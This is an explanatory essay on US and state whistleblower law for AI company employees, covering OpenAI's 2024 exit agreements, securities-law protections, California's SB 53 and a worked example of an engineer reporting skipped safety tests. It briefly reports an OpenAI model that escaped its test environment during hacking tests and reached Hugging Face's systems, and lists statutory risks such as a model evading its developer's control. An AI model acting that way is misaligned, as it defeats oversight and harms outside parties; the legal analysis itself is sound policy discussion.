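# Whistleblower protection for AI lab employees, and its gaps for those with dependants

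## What whistleblower law does, and what an AI lab employee stands to lose

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, the board, a regulator or sometimes the press. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for certain kinds of report. Staff at companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often see how a model behaves in testing well before any outsider can. They also have an unusual amount to lose by talking about it, because much of their pay may be in shares they cannot yet sell.

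### Five questions to put to a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws differ a great deal, and a worker who qualifies under one may get nothing from another. Most of the differences come out in the answers to five questions:

1. Whom does the law protect?
2. What may they report?
3. To whom may they report it?
4. Who must prove what?
5. What does a worker who wins get?

Whether a whistleblower law covers a worker often depends on the worker's contract. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, for instance, covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece in favour of stronger federal law. An engineer at a private company cannot use that Act, and a contractor who tests models for the same company may not be covered by statutes that protect the engineer.

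Depending on the law, a protected report may concern any breach of law, a breach of certain named laws, or a danger of a certain size. Some laws protect reports made through an internal channel, which is a reporting route inside the company, while others protect only reports made through an external channel to a regulator or other public authority. A worker may be protected when reporting facts to an agency but not when giving the same facts to a journalist. A report is a protected disclosure if its content, recipient and author all meet the law's conditions. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to a worker because of a protected disclosure, from dismissal to a bad reference.

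Much of the difficulty is in proving that an employer dismissed somebody because she complained, since employers seldom write that down. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right, so much depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under a strict rule, the worker must show that her report was the real reason for the dismissal. Under a more lenient one, she need only show that it contributed, and the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Laws also differ on whether the danger must turn out to be real or a reasonable belief in it is enough.

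A worker who wins a retaliation case may get the job back, lost pay, damages or legal fees, depending on the statute. Cases can take years, so some laws provide for interim relief, a court or agency order that restores a job or pay before the case is decided. For someone with rent due next month, that may be worth more than a larger sum at the end.

### At-will employment and the danger that breaks no law

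Employment is at will by default in nearly every American state, including California. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law provides otherwise. A company can therefore lawfully dismiss a researcher over an unwelcome safety memo unless the researcher can show that an exception applies.

Whistleblower protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific forms of wrongdoing, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception they name. This leaves out much of what an AI researcher might want to report. For example, a company that cuts a month of safety testing to meet a launch date may be acting dangerously without breaking any law.

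Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking abilities broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body would have had any protection. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, so a lawyer might try to present the warning as a report of one. But before the incident, the employee could only have predicted what the model might do, and it is far from obvious that a company commits an offence when its model does something nobody told it to do.

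Other warnings involve no actual or expected offence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. A statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not cover a warning like that.

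The usual proposal is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, a test that federal law already applies to government employees. This would help the employee in the Hugging Face example, but it would probably do less for Coxon, whose warning concerned the direction of a whole industry. It also creates a problem for employers, because people at AI companies disagree about danger as part of their ordinary work, and a manager may find it hard to know which disagreements the law now protects.

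### How AI companies pay their staff

Salary is only part of an AI lab employee's pay. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for a workforce of about 4,000. A few very large grants can pull an average well above what a typical employee holds, but even a fraction of $1.5 million would exceed most people's salaries. This arrangement is an old one in the technology industry. Business Insider describes staff accepting relatively lower starting salaries for the chance of a much larger sum years later.

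Employees earn equity (shares or rights to shares) on a schedule. The part they have already earned is vested, and anyone who resigns or is dismissed loses the unvested part, even if their contract has no clause about criticism. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where by his account nothing vests before six months, so he left with no Anthropic equity, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

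Vested equity poses a different problem because its owner often cannot sell it. Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees must wait for a tender offer, which lets them sell some of their shares, or for the company to list on the stock market. After a listing, a "lockup" bars insiders from selling for a further period. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to start a business. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the listing and the lockup, and called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He also thought that the company's value might fall by half. Ho was not reporting any wrongdoing, but if a former employee in his position wanted to, a large part of his savings would depend on the share price and selling rules of the company he was criticising.

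### Two kinds of silence agreement

A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, but someone bound by one may still call the company reckless as long as they reveal none. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism relies only on public facts. A former employee who called the company's published safety report inadequate would breach a non-disparagement agreement but not a non-disclosure agreement.

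AI developers have real secrets, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and non-disclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies. A ban on criticism that reveals no secrets is much harder to justify on safety grounds. OpenAI's exit papers imposed both restrictions and made the employee's vested equity depend on them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee a letter and a "general release", a contract in which the employee gives up legal claims. Staff held their equity as units in a holding company. According to the letter, an employee with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them, but the release itself became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. In return, the employee received only the right to keep units already earned.

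The employee, for their part, had to keep proprietary information secret "at all times", which included computer programs, staffing, practices and "philosophies". They could never make disparaging statements to any third party that were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. The employee also gave up legal claims, including those for whistleblowing under federal or state law, and any remaining dispute would go to private arbitration instead of a jury.

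On paper, the employee could still file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but gave up any money that might result. The clauses on criticism barred the employee from taking criticism to the press or the public.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in the spring of 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts him among eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left. He refused to sign, which put at risk equity that Time values at about $2 million. He wrote publicly at the time that the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and that they were doing fine.

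On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, saying that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Documents leaked a few days later made his claim of ignorance hard to accept. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers that used employees' equity as leverage, though he may have signed them without reading closely. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was not a neutral party, because he by then worked for Anthropic,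 a competitor, and the filing was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May. In a memo to former employees, which NBC Los Angeles quoted, it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. That exception seems to have applied to some former employees, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority" of them rather than all.

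Kokotajlo had risked the money, and OpenAI did not cancel his units. The company backed down after a week of bad press, without an order from any court or regulator. Press attention is a poor substitute for a legal right, because most employees cannot count on a journalist taking up their case. The company's promise also covered only cancellation, and the value of private shares depends on being able to sell them. OpenAI had warned one former employee who declined to sign that he could not take part in future tender offers, according to papers that Vox reviewed. The company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Whistleblowers later took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator.

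### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, appeared twelve days after the memo. Of its 13 signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

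The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. Second, it would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would support a culture of open criticism in which staff could also speak to the public, so long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before publishing.

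The demands answer three of the five questions fairly fully: who may speak, about what, and to whom. They don't address proof or what an employee gets if a company breaks its promises. The financial promise covers only vested benefits, so it would not protect against a loss like Coxon's.

Critics also found the letter short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had released GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The article suggested that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more, which is plausible but makes the charge hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, though The Decoder observed that Altman was a member of the committee.

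### Dependants, and where the proposals part

Many employees have dependants, people who rely on them for income, care, health insurance or immigration status, such as a child, a partner without a job or an elderly parent. Dismissal ends the employee's salary and claim to unvested equity. It may also end the household's health insurance. Under the 2024 exit letter, OpenAI medical cover stopped on the last day of the month of departure, and the employee had to pay to continue it. A partner and children whose visas depend on the employee's may lose the right to stay in the country. Blacklisting, an open or tacit understanding among employers not to hire a person, can turn months without pay into years, especially in an industry with few employers. Legal fees come out of the same savings the household is living on. Under OpenAI's release, an employee could tell a spouse, domestic partner, parents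 and children about its terms, but was liable for the breach if one of them repeated those terms to anyone else.

There are four main views on where protection should come from. The first is that existing American law already covers the serious cases, and employees mainly need to know how to use it. The second is that AI companies need laws written for them, because warnings about dangers that break no law require a separate rule. The third is to follow the European Union and Britain, whose protections cover workers in all industries, including AI. The fourth, favored by the companies, is internal reporting backed by confidentiality, which keeps sensitive technical information from spreading. These views differ on whether the protection works for people who rely on it, whether it covers losses to an employee's family, and what AI developers would still have to add.

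## The case that existing American law already protects them

American law already gives strong rights to an AI company employee who reports that the company is deceiving its investors. Federal law protects her if she tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. If it is listed, she is also protected when she tells her manager. The SEC may pay her a share of the money it collects, and her employer cannot lawfully use a non-disclosure agreement to stop her from reporting to the SEC. State laws add protection for reports of other kinds of lawbreaking.

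Outright defenders of this view are hard to find, because people who write about the existing laws usually want new ones as well. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that AI employees can sometimes rely on the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, but it also supports a federal bill written for AI companies. Senators introduced that bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so for now most employees have only existing law.

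There is still a good argument that existing law protects AI lab employees, because AI developers need enormous sums from investors and some of what they tell those investors concerns safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also describes strict guardrails against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a company told investors such things while skipping its own safety tests, an employee who reported the skipped tests might also be reporting securities fraud.

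Laws that reward people for reporting fraud also have a long record. Luskin credits whistleblowers' tips with nearly $53 billion, or about 70 per cent, of the civil money that the United States recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. But those tips were about cheating the government out of money, which is very different from a researcher's belief that a model is dangerous.

### Four laws and the five questions

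The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 both protect people who report securities fraud. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and New York also have whistleblower laws that apply to every industry.

| | Dodd-Frank, section 922 | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | California Labor Code 1102.5 | New York Labor Law 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Employees of any company, listed or private | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Employees in California | Current and former employees in New York, and many independent contractors |
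| What may they report? | Possible breaches of securities law | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, fraud on shareholders | Breaches of state or federal statutes, or of local, state or federal regulations | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| To whom? | The SEC | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | A government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying the employer |
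| Who must prove what? | The employee: that the employer acted because of the report | The employee: that the report contributed. The employer: that it would have acted anyway | As under Sarbanes-Oxley | The employee: retaliation. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds |
| What does a winner get? | The job back, double back pay, legal fees | The job back, back pay with interest, special damages, legal fees | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 | The job back or future pay, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |

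All four laws protect an employee who turns out to be mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable, but none protects a report to a newspaper.

### Dodd-Frank and the employee who tells her boss first

Dodd-Frank is the most generous of the four laws. Under the text in Phillips & Cohen's *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection*, if a case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. On a $50 million penalty, that would be between $5 million and $15 million. For an employee who has given up unvested shares, an award of that size might replace much of the loss. She can also apply anonymously, as long as a lawyer represents her.

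Protection against retaliation is separate from awards and does not depend on the SEC bringing a case. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue directly in federal court, generally within six years, and claim twice her lost pay.

The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* showed the law's weakness. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Rules the SEC adopted in 2020 also require the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation.

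Most people who see something wrong at work tell their boss first, and companies encourage them to. An employee who is fired for doing so has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if she writes to the SEC the next day.

Dodd-Frank applies to private companies, including OpenAI. The ban on defrauding investors covers private companies when they sell shares, although Luskin mentions only listed companies and those registered with the SEC. The SEC used the ban in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company. OpenAI has been seeking about $30 billion from investors, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, and lying to them would be illegal even though its shares do not trade on an exchange.

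An employer may be able to keep a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim out of open court. Federal appeals courts in Philadelphia and New York have held that employees who agreed to private arbitration must arbitrate these claims.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the 180-day limit

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees in Somers's position, because it protects those who report only to a supervisor. It applies to companies that have a class of shares registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, according to the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. It also applies to subsidiaries whose results appear in those companies' consolidated accounts, and to contractors.

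The employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. That is a short time for somebody who has just lost her job and may be looking for another, and missing the deadline usually ends the claim. The department investigates and can order the company to take her back while the case continues. If the department has not reached a final decision within another 180 days, she may move the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The employer cannot force the claim into arbitration, even if she signed an arbitration agreement.

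The burden of proof is unusually favourable to employees. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank, said that UBS had dismissed him for reporting pressure to slant his research in favour of its trading business. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it must find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that Murray had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that his managers bore him ill will. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

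This may be the statute's most valuable rule for an AI researcher. A manager who finds a colleague's safety memos tiresome may sincerely believe he is firing her for being difficult to work with. Under *Murray*, his sincerity is not a defense if the memos were a protected disclosure and contributed to his decision.

The section's original text, which the Department of Labor reproduces, lists reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest and "special damages", including legal fees. Courts have allowed special damages for emotional distress and harm to reputation. The section also entitles the employee to relief that makes her "whole", and a lawyer would argue that this includes shares that would have vested if she had stayed.

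### What Anthropic's share listing changed

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A company must register its shares with the SEC to trade there, so Anthropic came within section 806 by that date at the latest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the filing. An Anthropic employee who tells only her manager about a suspected fraud on investors now has a federal claim if the company retaliates, whereas a few weeks before the listing she would have had to rely on state law.

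OpenAI's staff do not have this protection. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026 and had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he expects the company to be ready in 2027. A confidential draft neither registers a class of shares nor creates a duty to file reports, so it does not trigger section 806. An OpenAI employee who suspects securities fraud must therefore go to the SEC to get federal protection from retaliation, while an Anthropic employee can start with her manager.

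Protection at the other large developers depends on whether the company or its parent is listed. Meta is listed, and so is Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. xAI is a subsidiary of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, so xAI's staff gained protection then if SpaceX includes xAI's results in its group accounts. However, many Google DeepMind employees work in London, and American courts have generally refused to apply section 806 to people employed abroad.

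In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 could also protect employees of a private firm working under contract for a public company. An outside tester who finds that Anthropic has misled shareholders might rely on that ruling. An OpenAI employee who argued that OpenAI is itself a contractor to listed companies would probably fail, because several lower courts have refused to extend the ruling to workers whose complaints were unrelated to fraud on the public company's own shareholders.

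The listing also makes it easier for employees to sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. After that, a former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic can sell vested shares on the open market without needing an invitation to the next tender offer. Employees can still lose unvested shares as easily as before.

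### Contracts that discourage a report

An employee who thinks she has signed away her right to report may not use it. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC (2011) adopted under Dodd-Frank, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to, breaks the rule. A contract that requires an employee to get permission before contacting the SEC also breaks it.

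The SEC has applied the rule to private companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The agreements did not forbid anyone to talk to the SEC, but the SEC considered the loss of awards enough to discourage reports.

OpenAI's 2024 exit papers took away awards in the same way. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to Gary Gensler, then SEC chair. According to Luskin, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them forfeit whistleblower compensation. The compensation allegation matches the exit papers. Those papers did permit contact with agencies, so the other allegations are harder to reconcile with them and may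 refer to other contracts.

OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. No SEC penalty or public finding has come to light, but that doesn't clear the company, because the SEC often closes investigations without announcing it. An employee usually cannot sue under Rule 21F-17 herself, so if the SEC decides not to act, the rule does little for her beyond giving her lawyer an argument that the clause is unenforceable.

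A useful report about an AI model may have to disclose trade secrets about how the company built or tested it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. A company could not use trade-secret law against an engineer who sent confidential test results to the SEC on those terms, but it might still dismiss her, because the Act does not protect her job.

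### California and New York

California's section 1102.5 is much broader than the federal securities laws. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of almost any state or federal law, including those who report it to their own manager. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This is important for safety staff, because their employer could otherwise argue that they were only doing their job. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and those whose employer punishes them because it fears they are about to report something.

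A case against xAI will show how far this law extends. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he claims to have warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. These are allegations, and neither company had responded when the newspaper published its story.

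Section 1102.5 might not protect a warning that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was dangerous, so Kim's suit presents his warnings as predictions of lawbreaking. A court will have to decide whether a prediction counts. He also alleges that his supervisor tried to get around European Union safety rules by misrepresenting figures, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Section 1102.5 covers American laws and regulations, so he would have to show that this conduct, which seems the most concrete breach he alleges, broke one of those too. The federal securities laws probably offer him little, because xAI was private when it dismissed him and the 180-day limit had passed by the time SpaceX listed nine months later.

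Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. An engineer in a New York office who thought that a model could help people make biological weapons could tell her supervisor so without recasting her concern as a legal violation. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. But most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work outside New York, and the law is unlikely to help an employee in San Francisco.

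### An engineer and a published safety policy

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for an AI developer listed on the Nasdaq. The company has published a safety policy under which it tests each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. She believes the company released a model before finishing those tests, and she wants to tell someone.

She reports to her manager first. If she reasonably believes that the company told investors it was following the policy, section 806 protects her report. Her claim will be easier to prove if she reported in writing and mentioned the investors, because a message that says only "we skipped the cyber tests" looks like a technical complaint. Dodd-Frank does not protect her yet. Under section 1102.5, a breach of company policy is not automatically a breach of law. However, California's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest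 developers to follow the safety policies they publish, so she can reasonably say that skipping the tests broke a state statute. If she worked for OpenAI, section 806 would not cover her, and this state claim would be her main protection.

Her manager tells her to drop it, and she writes to the SEC. Dodd-Frank now protects her, as do section 806 and section 1102.5, which both cover reports to a federal agency. Rule 21F-17 prevents the company from holding her to her non-disclosure agreement, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers the test results she attaches if she sends them in confidence. At OpenAI she would have all of this except section 806. She is in a strong legal position, but the SEC might not act on her report. It polices what companies tell investors and cannot order a developer to finish a safety test.

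After three months without an answer, she calls a journalist. None of the laws in the table protects that call. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their jobs after giving a Seattle newspaper information about Boeing's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California held that section 806 did not protect them, because the statute lists who an employee may report to and the press is not on the list. Dodd-Frank and the two state laws don't protect reports to the press either. The company could also sue her for breach of contract, and for taking trade secrets if she handed over the test results. Federal labour law lets many employees talk publicly about their working conditions, but a model's cyber tests would rarely count as a working condition.

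Her earlier reports would still give her some protection. If the company dismissed her after the newspaper story, she could argue that her letter to the SEC had contributed to the decision. The company would answer that it dismissed her for the leak, and its case would be much easier to make than if she had never spoken to the newspaper.

### When a danger has to be described as a fraud

The main objection to relying on these laws is that, outside New York, they don't protect the engineer for reporting a danger alone. She is worried that people will use the model to attack hospitals or power stations, but to be protected from dismissal she has to raise what the company told its shareholders or find a statute it has broken.

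Courts do not always accept this. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology* (2014), an engineer at a listed company complained that colleagues were approving fire-safety designs without proper review. The company dismissed him, and he sued under section 806, arguing that the practice amounted to a fraud on shareholders. Although bad fire-safety designs can kill people, a federal appeals court ruled against him because the connection between the designs and the shareholders was too weak for his belief to be reasonable.

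An AI company's frankness with investors can make the problem worse. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger it has described in such terms. But a warning protects a company only so far. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over filings that described privacy failures as a possibility when Google had already found a serious flaw in its Google+ social network. An employee who knew that a test had already failed, while investors were reading that it might, would have a much better case than one who disagreed with the company about the odds of a disaster.

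The SEC's interest in AI companies also centres on matters other than safety. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) covers an interview in which the agency's head of enforcement said it was monitoring what AI companies tell investors, amid concerns about a possible AI bubble, circular deals and the sustainability of spending. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes actions over a trading platform that did no trading, trading bots that did not exist and a start-up with an invented waiting list. In the start-up case, the former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and return $50,000 with interest. Two earlier AI cases, from 2024, brought in $400,000 in total. None of these sums would have met the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award on its own.

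A defender of existing law can reply that American law often deals with dangerous conduct through fraud law. Theranos gave patients unreliable blood-test results, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. AI developers also make promises to customers and government agencies. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud in a federal contract and keep part of what the government recovers. The Act also protects against retaliation, so an employee who knew that a developer had lied about safety testing to win such a contract could seek protection without alleging fraud against shareholders.

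California law offers a more promising reply, because some of its statutes are broad enough to cover unsafe development directly. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued the company under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If careless testing of a dangerous model breaks these laws, section 1102.5 protects an employee in California who reports it to her manager or to the state.

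This reply is good, but it depends on a legal theory that the courts have not settled. An employee only needs the theory to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong, and she can now point out that the state's lawyers believe it. Someone who foresaw the Hugging Face attack in June 2026 could not have pointed to either lawsuit. She would have had to work out for herself that a badly isolated test environment might be a public nuisance, and then risk her job on a judge finding that belief reasonable.

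## The case for laws written for AI companies

The engineer in San Francisco could get protection only by connecting her worry about cyberattacks to a violation of the law or a misled shareholder. A law written for AI companies could protect her for reporting the danger itself. California has had a limited law of this kind since January 2026, and a broader bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

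The bill's sponsors talk mostly about secrecy. Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator from Iowa who introduced it, is concerned that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from reporting (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). His Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, worried that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group campaigning for the bill, similarly argues that insiders may be the first to recognise a problem (Smulison, *The Future of AI Regulation*).

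The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Koch, helps AI company insiders raise concerns and makes a more legal argument. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that current whistleblower statutes are older than today's most advanced AI and can miss the people best placed to notice a danger. In their article with Sayidali, they add that many of the most serious risks are "not yet illegal".

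A developer usually learns about a new danger before legislators do, so when an employee notices it, there may be no rule against it yet. Most whistleblower laws therefore protect her least before anyone has been harmed, when her warning could do the most good. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress has acted late before. It passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis.

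This is a good argument for protecting reports of danger, but not necessarily only at AI companies. An engineer at a chemical plant may also know about a danger that nobody has banned, and New York's general law would protect that engineer as well as an AI company's employee. The better argument for a separate law is that AI companies have unusual ways of keeping people quiet, such as deciding when staff can sell their shares, and that they rely on outside testers whom employment law tends not to cover. California's law addresses neither problem, and the federal bill addresses them only in part.

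### What California's SB 53 added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the list is probably longer now.

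SB 53 helps every employee of these companies in California, because it creates new rules whose violation they can report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about how they manage that risk. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to a manager or a government agency, so an accountant who reports that the company hid an incident has the same protection as the head of safety.

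SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which begins at section 1107 of the Labor Code, protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk".

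It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or loss of property. An information-security engineer helps prevent such access, so she may be covered even if she has never worked on a safety team. A narrower reading might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

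### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways that the statute lists:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
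- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A danger to exactly 50 people does not qualify. If a criminal gang directed a model to shut down hospital computers, the attack would not be on the list, however many patients died, because people would be in charge of it. A danger that threatened hundreds of people separately over several months would not qualify either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

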